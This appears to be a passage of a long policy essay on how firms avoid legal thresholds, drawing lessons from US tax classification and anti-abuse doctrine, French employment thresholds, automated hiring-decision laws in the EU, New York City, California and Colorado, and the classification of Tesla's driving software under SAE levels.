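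The company had only two of the four corporate characteristics, so it was classified as a partnership and paid no corporate tax. Yet its 22 non-managing members could let the managers run the business and risk only what they had invested, much like shareholders.

The two "no" answers did burden the members, because Wyoming's drafters made the restrictions on selling their interests and continuing the company "bullet proof", meaning that members could not contract out of them. According to Hamill, lawyers promoting the LLC worried that this would confine it to small ventures whose owners knew each other. They lobbied the IRS for looser conditions and largely got them at the end of 1994.

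Fewer than a hundred firms used Wyoming's LLC statute in its first decade, while the IRS was undecided about how to tax LLCs. After the 1988 ruling, other states copied the statute, and the IRS encouraged their drafters to call for advice on how to keep LLCs from being classified as corporations. By the end of 1996, all fifty states had LLC statutes. The number of LLCs filing tax returns rose from 17,000 for 1993 to 119,000 for 1995 and 809,000 for 2001.

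### A free choice, and what firms did with it

By 1996 the Treasury was dissatisfied with its test for classifying businesses. In *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1996), the IRS acknowledged that a business could usually get partnership treatment while being "virtually indistinguishable" from a corporation. The IRS had issued 17 rulings on individual states' LLC statutes, and small firms without good advisers could miss out on treatment that larger firms easily obtained by paying for advice. The test no longer tracked any important difference between businesses, and its main effect was to generate legal fees.

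From 1 January 1997, most unincorporated businesses could choose whether to be taxed as corporations. Under the final rules, which the IRS published in December 1996 and lawyers call "check-the-box", an American business of this kind can file a form electing to be taxed as a corporation. If it doesn't, the IRS treats it as a partnership if it has two or more owners, and ignores it and taxes the owner directly if it has one. A business that changes its classification by election must normally wait five years before changing it again.

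One distinction survived from 1987, when Congress decided to tax most publicly traded partnerships as corporations, whatever their other characteristics. A business can easily redraft its dissolution clause, but it can't give up public trading without losing the benefits it wanted from the stock market.

The election helped American firms escape subpart F, a set of anti-avoidance provisions that makes American owners pay tax immediately on certain income of the foreign companies they control, such as interest from a related company. The IRS's *Treatment of Hybrid Arrangements under Subpart F* (1998) describes how this worked. Suppose an American group owns a manufacturer in a country with a 30 percent tax rate. The manufacturer has a branch in a tax haven, and both countries treat the branch as a separate company. The branch lends money to the manufacturer, which pays it $10 million in interest.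 The manufacturer deducts the interest and saves $3 million in tax in its own country, while the haven charges the branch little or no tax. Because of the election, American tax law treats the branch as part of the manufacturer, so it recognizes no loan between them and no interest that subpart F could tax.

The IRS announced in January 1998 that it would stop this and issued regulations in March. Congress, taxpayers and their advisers objected, and the IRS withdrew the regulations within months. In July 1999 the Treasury put off any new rules for at least six years, according to Granberg's *Subpart F treatment of hybrid branches and partnerships*. Apple used the election, along with other provisions, to defer US tax on $44 billion of offshore income between 2009 and 2012. The 1996 rules saved small American firms the cost of a lawyer, but they also gave multinationals a valuable new tool.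 Officials had half expected this, since they had promised in the rules to monitor cross-border use.

### Economic substance

Courts developed *Gregory* into a broader principle, the economic substance doctrine, under which they disregard a transaction that does little except save tax. Some courts would accept a transaction that had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, while others insisted on both. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code and required both. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Effects on federal income tax don't count towards either requirement.

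A firm can point to an expected profit, but the profit must be substantial compared with the tax saving. If a scheme should earn $50,000 before tax and save $5 million in tax, the profit is 1 percent of the saving and probably won't help. If it doesn't, the firm owes the $5 million plus a 20 percent penalty of $1 million. The penalty doubles to $2 million if the firm did not adequately disclose the relevant facts to the IRS. Good faith is no defence, even if the firm relied on a respected lawyer's opinion.

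The usual complaint about the economic substance doctrine is that nobody can tell in advance when it will apply. Congress limited section 7701(o) to transactions for which the doctrine is "relevant" and left the courts to decide what that means. In 2023 a federal court in Colorado did not treat relevance as a separate requirement. Two years later the US Tax Court held that judges must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, blames the unpredictability on courts' traditional framing of anti-abuse doctrines as lists of factors about the taxpayer's conduct that ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, with inconsistent results. The IRS seems to have had doubts too, because from 2011 to 2022 its examiners needed a senior official's approval before they could invoke the doctrine against a large business.

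The complaint may be overstated. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the *New York University Law Review*, concludes that more than a century of opinions, taken together, show where legal planning turns into abuse. Those opinions offer some guidance to a large company with tax counsel. An autonomy law would start without such opinions, and its first few years would probably resemble the crypto disputes more closely.

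The UK chose a narrower rule with more safeguards. Its general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, lets the tax authority HMRC cancel the advantage from an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The rule uses "reasonable" twice so that a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if someone else could reasonably defend it. HMRC must also put its case to an independent advisory panel before it acts, and a court must take the panel's opinion into account. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a company that had rewarded its directors through a scheme involving gold bullion.

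The British rule therefore gives more warning than section 7701(o), but it will allow schemes that are merely clever. The panel may be the more useful idea for AI agents. A few engineers and recruiters could advise on whether an approval step is a sham. They could do so sooner than courts could build up case law, and with more knowledge of how recruiters work.

### Firms with 49 employees

If people arrange their affairs around a numerical threshold, data should show it. French employment law is a good test because several duties, including setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff, begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

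Their method relies on the fact that in most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, roughly in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of employees. On that curve, only about 4 percent fewer firms should have 50 employees than have 49, since (49/50)² is 0.96. In the French records, firms cluster just below 50 employees, and then the numbers drop sharply. The three economists fitted a model in which each firm weighs the cost of the duties against the profit from growing. The pattern matched duties with a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely, though these totals depend heavily on the model.

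Clustering like this is good evidence that firms respond to the threshold, but it doesn't show how. A firm with 49 employees may have stopped hiring, put its next ten workers into a sister company or miscounted. *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared firms' self-reported headcounts with social security records of individual workers. The clustering was much smaller in the social security records, so much of it was probably misreporting rather than lost growth.

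Clustering at a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold has failed. If a law covered agents that send more than ten messages without approval, many agents might pause at exactly ten. That could be what lawmakers wanted, if someone read the ten messages during the pause. A smooth distribution wouldn't prove that firms were complying honestly either, because a firm could run a hundred agents that send nine messages each.

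### Whether a vague backstop keeps the rules simple

Weisbach (1999), in *Formalism in the Tax Law*, argued that exact rules in tax can be more complicated than vague standards, though most people assume the opposite. A short rule handles common transactions well and gets a few uncommon ones wrong. In many fields those errors hardly matter, but taxpayers seek out the transactions a tax rule gets wrong, and those transactions become common. "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so," Levmore (1999) wrote in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, a comment on Weisbach.

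A lawmaker who relies on rules alone must close each gap with another rule, and each new rule has gaps too. Suppose 2 percent of firms have an "approve all" button when the autonomy law passes, and 60 percent have one a year later. The legislature bans bulk approval. Vendors switch to one click per applicant, with the next name loading automatically, so the legislature sets a minimum time per click. Weisbach proposes leaving the short rule alone and adding a background standard that lets officials disregard arrangements designed to defeat its purpose. Ordinary taxpayers follow the rule, and the standard never affects them. Those it might affect have less reason to look for gaps, so the drafters can leave more of them open.

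The objection from legal certainty is that a rule loses much of its point when people can't rely on it. A firm that complies exactly with the statute and still pays a penalty has not had fair warning, and the official who decides what counts as abuse has power that the legislature never spelled out. The standard also favours the IRS, which can argue that a transaction's substance differs from its form, while a taxpayer who picked the wrong form usually can't. Levmore doesn't find this troubling, and compares it to the way airlines give away the seats of late passengers but pay nothing when the plane is late, which most people accept. Levmore also points to safe harbours, which guarantee a result to anyone who meets their conditions and leave everybody else to argue their case. These give cautious firms most of the certainty they want.

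Weisbach seems right about the direction of the effect, at least where people can easily change their behaviour. It is less clear whether the rules stay simple. The American tax code did not get shorter after 2010, and Congress may have written as many detailed rules as it would have without section 7701(o). Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, which depends on how often a situation arises, also needs adjusting if a rule can make a rare situation common.

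Levmore also suggests reducing gaming by keeping part of the rule secret. Congress might announce that a low tax rate applies after a required holding period of between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period after the year ends. Levmore calls this a double blind rule, because the government fixes the period before seeing what taxpayers do. A regulator could similarly keep its test cases for AI hiring agents private. Keeping the legal threshold secret would be much harder to defend to a firm that has to decide whether to pay for an audit.

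### Moving these lessons to AI agents

The approach in the Kintner regulations carries over easily to AI agents. A law might cover any agent with the "higher" score on at least three of the five attributes that Cihon and colleagues rated. A hiring agent that can run any code, can reach both the internet and the host computer, and never consults the recruiter would have exactly three. If the firm changed one setting so that the agent asked for human input at the end of the run, after the 950 rejections had gone out, the agent would have only two and the law would no longer apply. The firm could make that change in a minute, whereas Hamilton Brothers needed a state legislature to act and then waited eleven years for the 1988 ruling.

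Any law that adds up features and weights them equally will have this problem, because firms will give up whichever feature they need least. A lawmaker could instead make one feature decisive, as Congress did with public trading, and choose one that firms would be very reluctant to give up. For the hiring agent, that might be rejecting applicants whose files no one has opened, since the firm bought the agent to avoid opening files.

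The Treasury eventually let businesses choose their own category. When a business elects to be a partnership, the main loser is the government, which offered the choice. That solution would not work here, because letting the hiring firm elect to be "supervised" would hurt the applicants, who had no part in the decision.

The effects half of the economic substance test would work better for AI rules than the purpose half. Gregory could not name a business purpose for Averill, but a firm can always name a purpose for a human approval step, because human oversight sounds responsible whatever the motive. A regulator would do better to ask whether the step changed what happened to anybody.

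But the regulator has to know what the recruiter did, and tax authorities can learn such facts more easily. Gregory reported her sale on a tax return, so the two sides disagreed only about how to classify it. Banks and employers also send the IRS their own figures, which it can check against the return. A firm that uses a hiring agent normally files nothing comparable. Lawmakers could require firms to report each year which agents they use and which approval settings they changed, with a higher penalty for anything they left out. The requirement would have to cover every employer above a certain size, including those that think the law doesn't apply to them. Otherwise, firms that had deliberately arranged to fall outside the law would never file.

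Tax law's remedy is also hard to apply to AI agents. When a court disregards a sham transaction, it works out the tax as if the sham had not happened, and the government collects the unpaid tax with interest. But nobody can work out which of the 950 rejected applicants would have had an interview if an auditor had tested the agent first. The penalty is hard to set too. Twenty percent of the unpaid tax is a large sum in a $5 million scheme, but 20 percent of a £20,000 audit that the firm avoided is £4,000, or about £4 for each person it rejected.

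## Laws on automated decisions whose reach depends on a person's role

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if software did much of the deciding. The EU, New York City, California and Colorado all have such laws that cover hiring. Laws of this kind are harder to enforce than tax laws because often only the firm knows how much its staff contributed to a decision, whereas tax officials can usually find out what a taxpayer did.

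A law on automated decisions can require a human role, as the review law does when it makes a person review each application before the firm rejects anybody. A law can also apply only to decisions that software makes without a person, which lets a firm avoid the law by adding human review. The first kind of law gives firms a reason to have people do less review, because firms have to pay for it, while the second gives them a reason to have people do more, or to claim that they do.

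### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's recitals is online recruiting without any human intervention. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by another law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

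Article 22 therefore uses the human role in both ways. If a person takes part before the decision, the article does not apply. If nobody does and the firm relies on one of those two exceptions, it must make a person available afterwards.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities therefore rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a single click by the recruiter would mean that the software had not acted alone.

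The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender her score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. If SCHUFA had won, only the lender would have had to explain the decision, and it lacked the information SCHUFA held.

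A vendor that scores job applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position, even if a recruiter at each employer makes the final choice. But the court did not say how strongly an employer must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The judgment is also less useful when a firm runs its own agent. The score and the decision then come from the same company, so the dispute is again about whether the recruiter had a real part in the decision.

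### New York City's three-part reading

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Whether the law applies therefore depends on people's part in the decision, but it does not require human review. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The employer may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

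"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed it by rule. As *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, sets out, a tool falls within the law if the employer does one of three things with its "simplified output", such as a score or ranking:

1. relies on it alone, "with no other factors considered"
2. uses it as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
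3. uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose the hiring firm marks applicants on the agent's score, years of experience, qualifications and a written test, each weighted at 25 percent. The second part doesn't apply, because the agent's score counts for no more than any other factor. It would apply if the firm raised the score's weight to 28 percent and cut the others to 24. But a factor's weight doesn't always reflect its influence. If nearly all the applicants have similar experience, the same degree and similar test results, the agent's score determines almost the whole ranking even at 25 percent.

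Whether these laws apply does not depend on how the software works. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. Someone who applied to both could be assessed by the same tool each time but have the protection of an audit at only one.

### Why silence is not evidence of a breach

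In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City.

The researchers warn against concluding that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the three-part reading. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Someone outside the firm can't tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the firms that comply but not those that don't.

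They also emailed employers to check whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. The sample over-represents employers that hire Cornell graduates, and firms that answer emails about compliance may not be typical, so 23 out of 26 is not an estimate for the city. But the replies do show that many employers rely on the law's definition of the tools it covers to argue that it does not apply to them.

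The published audits may also underrepresent bad results. An audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If the hiring agent shortlisted 5 percent of men and 4 percent of women, the ratio would be 0.8, and American regulators treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. The tools may really be that even-handed, but in a companion study, several auditors said that clients whose tools were covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, while not publishing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. So a firm might wait for the audit results before deciding whether the law applies to it.

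In December 2025, state auditors published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the State Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

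That last finding is an example of null compliance from the regulator's side. The gap between 17 and one has a different cause, because both sets of officials applied the same definition and one looked harder. Although the 17 were only possible violations, part of the law's poor record comes from weak enforcement, which a better definition would not have fixed.

DCWP has committed to adopting most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. However, the three-part reading appears unchanged. DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the rule's effective date, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not change the definition.

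### California's exemption for reviewed decisions

California's privacy regulations explicitly let businesses avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a human. From 1 January 2027, these rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output and how to use it, reviews and analyses it together with whatever else is relevant, and is free to reach a different decision as a result.

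These conditions are sensible and resemble the ones that European regulators read into Article 22. A recruiter who sees only a score would not meet them. But the conditions don't specify how long an analysis should take.

A business without such a reviewer has to tell people about the system before using it, explain how it reached a decision if they ask, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. An employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the system solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the system works without unlawful discrimination. Small firms may be exempt from all these requirements, because the regulations cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data.

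The exemption is attractive because it rewards a firm for doing what the review law would compel. A firm that pays trained recruiters to read applications properly avoids some paperwork, and a person reads its applicants' submissions. But a firm whose review is superficial may claim the exemption too. It then sends no notice, because by its own account the regulations don't apply, so the applicants never learn that there was a system to ask about. That makes the firm's claim harder for anyone to challenge.

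### Colorado's test for influence

Colorado's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing a 2024 act that never came into force. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output is used to "materially influence" a decision about a job, a loan, a home or another listed matter. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

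The statute excludes routine scheduling and the communication of decisions, as long as they do not materially influence who gets selected. The law therefore covers the hiring agent because it ranks candidates, not because it books interviews or emails rejections.

Having a human reviewer does not automatically take a system outside Colorado's law. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) contrasts this with California, but adds that a firm might still argue that the law does not apply if a person independently judged every case. The main dispute over the state's rules became how far to accept that argument. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test for whether an output is de minimis. The first required the output's effect to be "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while the second could also be met if independent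 factors played "a significantly larger role".

A recruiter might spend twenty minutes on an applicant's file, check a reference, form a view and also give some weight to the agent's score. The first version would probably cover the agent in this case, but the second might not. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) noted that the second gave employers a way to avoid coverage, provided that a qualified person did "real work on top of" the tool. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, had already asked for an even narrower trigger and pointed to California's.

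Under both versions, if the agent ranked or scored an applicant, the decision-maker looked at the result and the decision matched it, the state would presume that the output had mattered unless the firm showed otherwise. The October draft adopted the second version and kept this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption every time. He argued that the rule would penalise accurate software and remove a reason for firms to have anyone review its output.

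Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little. But when the evidence is ambiguous, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and it makes sense to put it on the firm, which holds the records and can decide what to log.

Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November, according to Staney (2026), who writes about recruitment, in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The rules keep a presumption for any ranking or score that the employer reviewed before or during the decision. To rebut it, Staney writes, an employer needs evidence of the other material the decision-maker consulted, the time they had and their power to overrule the score. California's test for human involvement does not include the time available.

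### A right to review after rejection

If the law applies, the hiring firm must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the system. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can have wrong data corrected. The firm must also provide "meaningful human review and reconsideration" "to the extent commercially reasonable", but only to rejected applicants who ask for it.

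The statute also sets requirements for a meaningful review. The reviewer must have the authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, be trained, and understand the system's purpose, inputs and limitations. They must consider the "relevant, available primary evidence", which in hiring presumably means the application itself. The statute also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". Most people worry about this failure, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer defaulted to the output or agreed with it after review.

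The August draft included requirements meant to make this easier to check. Fisher Phillips reports that it called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, where feasible, and barred AI from assisting in the review. A company would have had 45 days to respond and would have had to keep timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification. Crenshaw argued that the October version still required more than the statute did, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

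The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable", which ZwillGen suggests may let firms limit appeals when they make too many decisions to review individually. If so, the firms that had automated the most would have the best excuse. A firm that bought an agent because it gets 1,000 applications for a job could cite that volume as the reason nobody can look at an application again. The August draft addressed this by requiring the firm to prove, with specific evidence, that review was not commercially reasonable.

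Applicants cannot sue under the new law, though older discrimination laws still apply. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, and each applicant can count as a separate violation, so a case involving 950 applicants could bring penalties of up to $19 million. No firm is likely to pay that much for a first offence, but the risk might lead its general counsel to take the law seriously.

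### The hiring agent under three laws

Suppose the firm is large enough for California's regulations to cover it and fills the same job in New York City, California and Colorado. At first nobody reviews the agent's work, and it ranks 1,000 people and rejects 950 of them overnight. All three laws apply. New York City's applies because the firm relies on the ranking alone, which meets the first part of the city's reading. California's applies because no human is involved, and Colorado's applies because the ranking affects the outcome.

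Now the firm adds a recruiter who has training and full authority to overrule the agent. The recruiter spends ten seconds on each of the 950 files, with the agent's score on the screen. The review takes about two hours and 40 minutes. It would take 47 and a half hours at three minutes a file.

In New York, whether the law applies depends on how much weight the firm gives the score, and the recruiter's ten-second review matters little. If the firm's hiring policy lists the score as one of four equal criteria, the firm can say that the law doesn't apply and cite the recruiter's glance at the rest of the file as evidence. The city could answer that a person can't weigh four criteria in ten seconds, so the score must have prevailed, but it would first have to find out how long the recruiter spent.

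In California, the recruiter meets two of the three conditions for human involvement, since they understand the score and can change the decision. The dispute would be over whether they "review and analyse" anything, because ten seconds is only enough time to read a score and a job title. A regulator who saw the log should conclude that there was no human involvement, but the firm makes the first judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone.

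Colorado would presume that the score mattered because the recruiter looked at it. To rebut that, the firm would need evidence of how much time the recruiter had, and its own log of ten seconds would defeat the rebuttal. Those ten seconds also wouldn't count as the meaningful review the firm must provide afterwards, because that reviewer has to consider the application as well as the score.

| | No reviewer | Recruiter at ten seconds a file | What the firm owes if the law applies | Cheapest way out |
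|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City** | Applies | Depends on the weight the firm gives the score | A yearly bias audit, published results and notice to candidates | Write a policy that gives the score no more weight than another criterion |
| **California** | Applies | Should apply, but the firm can claim otherwise | Notice, an explanation on request and sometimes an opt-out or appeal | Have a trained recruiter with authority look at every file, and record it as analysis |
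| **Colorado** | Applies | Almost certainly applies | Notice, an account of each rejection, correction of data and human review on request | Have the agent summarise applications without scoring, ranking or recommending |

Some of these laws are much easier to avoid than others. A firm can avoid New York City's with a few hours of legal advice. It may not need a recruiter to take part, because ordinary software could add the agent's score to years of experience, with equal weights, and reject everyone below a cut-off. The city could reply that the total is a simplified output and that the firm relies on nothing else. But that dispute would be about how the total is calculated, and no person would have read an application in either case.

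Avoiding California's law takes two hours and 40 minutes of review per job if the review is a pretence and 47 and a half hours if it is real, and someone outside the firm can't easily tell which it is. Avoiding Colorado's is the most burdensome, because the firm has to give up the ranking, and if it must read 1,000 summaries it has lost most of what it paid for. It is a good sign for a legal trigger when the easiest way to avoid it removes what worried lawmakers. The danger is that the agent keeps ranking under another name, for instance by presenting its summaries "in order of relevance". A firm could cite the statute's exclusion for tools that only summarise or organise, but the obvious reply is that an order of relevance is a ranking.

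### Reading everyone or waiting for complaints

The Colorado firm could also accept that the law applies. Suppose each review on request takes half an hour, including a written answer. Reading all 950 files before rejecting anyone would take 47.5 hours, as long as 95 of those reviews, so waiting for complaints takes less time unless at least one applicant in ten complains. If only 2 percent do, the firm spends nine and a half hours on 19 people, and nobody reads the other 931 applications.

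This gives some support to Crenshaw's worry, though the presumption is only part of the cause. When a firm only has to review decisions on request, it has no strong reason to read files in advance, because doing so is expensive and removes little of its duty. It also has a reason to keep requests rare, and its notices give it many ways to do that. In the New York study, when students failed to find a notice or an audit report within their half hour, they had typically clicked through 17 or more pages.

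California's exemption encourages a firm to have a recruiter look at all 950 files, because the rules then don't apply. If the recruiter does the job properly, applicants are better off than in Colorado, where most will get a letter without anyone reading their file. If the recruiter spends ten seconds on each file, they are worse off, because in Colorado they would know about the agent and could ask a person to reconsider their application.

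Colorado's demand for proof might make independent human judgement more likely. Fisher Phillips advises employers to record when their decision-makers form a judgement and what independent information they used. A recruiter could write down a verdict before opening the agent's score, which the August notice listed as possible rebuttal evidence under the first version of the test. This would be strong evidence of independence, but the recruiter would have to do the work without the agent. A firm could avoid that work and still produce evidence by having its recruiters paste the same sentence into 950 records.

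## How driving levels, compute thresholds and capability tests are gamed

A company can avoid California's rules for self-driving cars by keeping a person in a supervising role, and the same is true of the state's rules on automated decisions. The driving rules are based on a scale that dates from 2014, so the graded levels that some people want for AI agents have been tested for longer in driving than in AI. Thresholds for AI models are much newer, but developers have already explained publicly how a capable model could fall below them.

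People use "gaming" loosely to cover three situations: a firm misdescribes its product to escape a rule, a firm honestly classifies its product as outside the rule's definition, or a rule leaves an opening that no firm has been shown to use. Only the first is evasion, and the second is lawful even if lawmakers regret the result. Very little of the evidence on cars and AI models shows evasion.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

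The driving scale is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE International, an engineers' association, last revised in April 2021. It sorts systems by how much of the "dynamic driving task" they perform. That task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't cope |
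|---|---|---|---|
| **0. No automation** | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| **1. Driver assistance** | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| **2. Partial automation** | System | Driver | Driver |
| **3. Conditional automation** | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| **4. High automation** | System | System | System, within set conditions such as one city |
| **5. Full automation** | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

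The important line is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of the person behind the wheel changes. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 2 driver supervises the system and intervenes whenever safety requires it, while a Level 3 user only has to be ready to take over. A passenger on a motorway might not notice the difference, because both cars steer, brake and keep their distance.

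SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the original version of the levels, calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave them legal force by applying its rules for autonomous vehicles from Level 3 upwards. A company that tests such a vehicle on public roads needs a permit and trained test drivers, and has to report collisions and how often its drivers take over, while these requirements don't apply to Level 2 cars.

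### How Tesla's software stayed at Level 2

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous because an employee had to watch them at all times. The DMV rejected this argument and cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber applied for a permit the following year. Uber had stated its position openly, so this was more a bad legal argument than a deception.

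Tesla made a similar argument and succeeded. In October 2020 it began giving selected customers a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), which could handle city streets. Stanford CIS (2021), a legal analysis, reports that Tesla told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a Level 2 feature. Tesla argued that the driver had to watch the road and remained responsible throughout. The DMV agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), the agency let Tesla's cars use public roads without reporting the data it required from companies testing autonomous vehicles, such as Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. Those companies also used trained safety drivers, while Tesla relied on its customers to test the software.

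The engineer Philip Koopman objected that this misread J3016. Koopman (2021) explains in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* that, under section 8.2 of the standard, the level depends on the designer's intention for the finished feature. A robotaxi prototype with a safety driver is still Level 4 because its maker intends to remove the driver later. If a supervisor were enough to make a car Level 2, any company could avoid the testing rules by hiring one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman (2021) concluded that states should treat the test release as Level 3 or 4, and that Tesla and the DMV should qualify the customers testing it under California's rules.

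Intention is hard to prove, though, and Tesla gave conflicting evidence about its own. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors to expect a million robotaxis the following year, but its letter to the DMV described driver assistance. Stanford CIS points out that Uber's test cars were on the road to develop the technology, while Teslas were there mainly because their occupants wanted to go somewhere. That difference helps Tesla's case, but customers can also be testing software while they drive somewhere.

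By January 2022 the DMV was "revisiting" its decision after safety advocates and other regulators raised concerns, according to Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge. It did not move the software to a higher level. Its main action against Tesla was a December 2025 ruling that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading terms for driver-assistance features, announced in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. In that ruling, the DMV assumed Tesla's classification was right and penalised the company for suggesting to buyers that the cars could do more.

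In April 2026 California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles and authorised heavy lorries under them, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter permits, stricter reporting and a required safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough. Stricter rules give companies more reason to avoid them by staying at Level 2. Tesla's software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was still at Level 2 in August, though TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that some owners rarely drive without it.

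Nobody has proved that Tesla evaded the law. It told the regulator how it classified the software, and the regulator accepted the classification. Koopman and Widen have the better reading of section 8.2, especially since Tesla began a robotaxi service in Texas in 2025 using a version of the same software. But Tesla's letter has turned out more accurate than Musk's forecast, because the product on sale in California has needed a supervising driver for six years.

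A vendor of hiring agents could copy the approach by writing in the manual that a recruiter must check every rejection. If the law graded agents by what their makers intend, that sentence would lower the agent's level whether or not any recruiter followed it. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has made less depend on a system's level. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as higher ones, so a maker can't avoid that duty by arguing that its software is only Level 2.

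### Getting more ability from the same training compute

A compute threshold measures the computing power that went into a model, and developers have several ways to make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. It still seems harder to dispute than a driving level, because it is a number.

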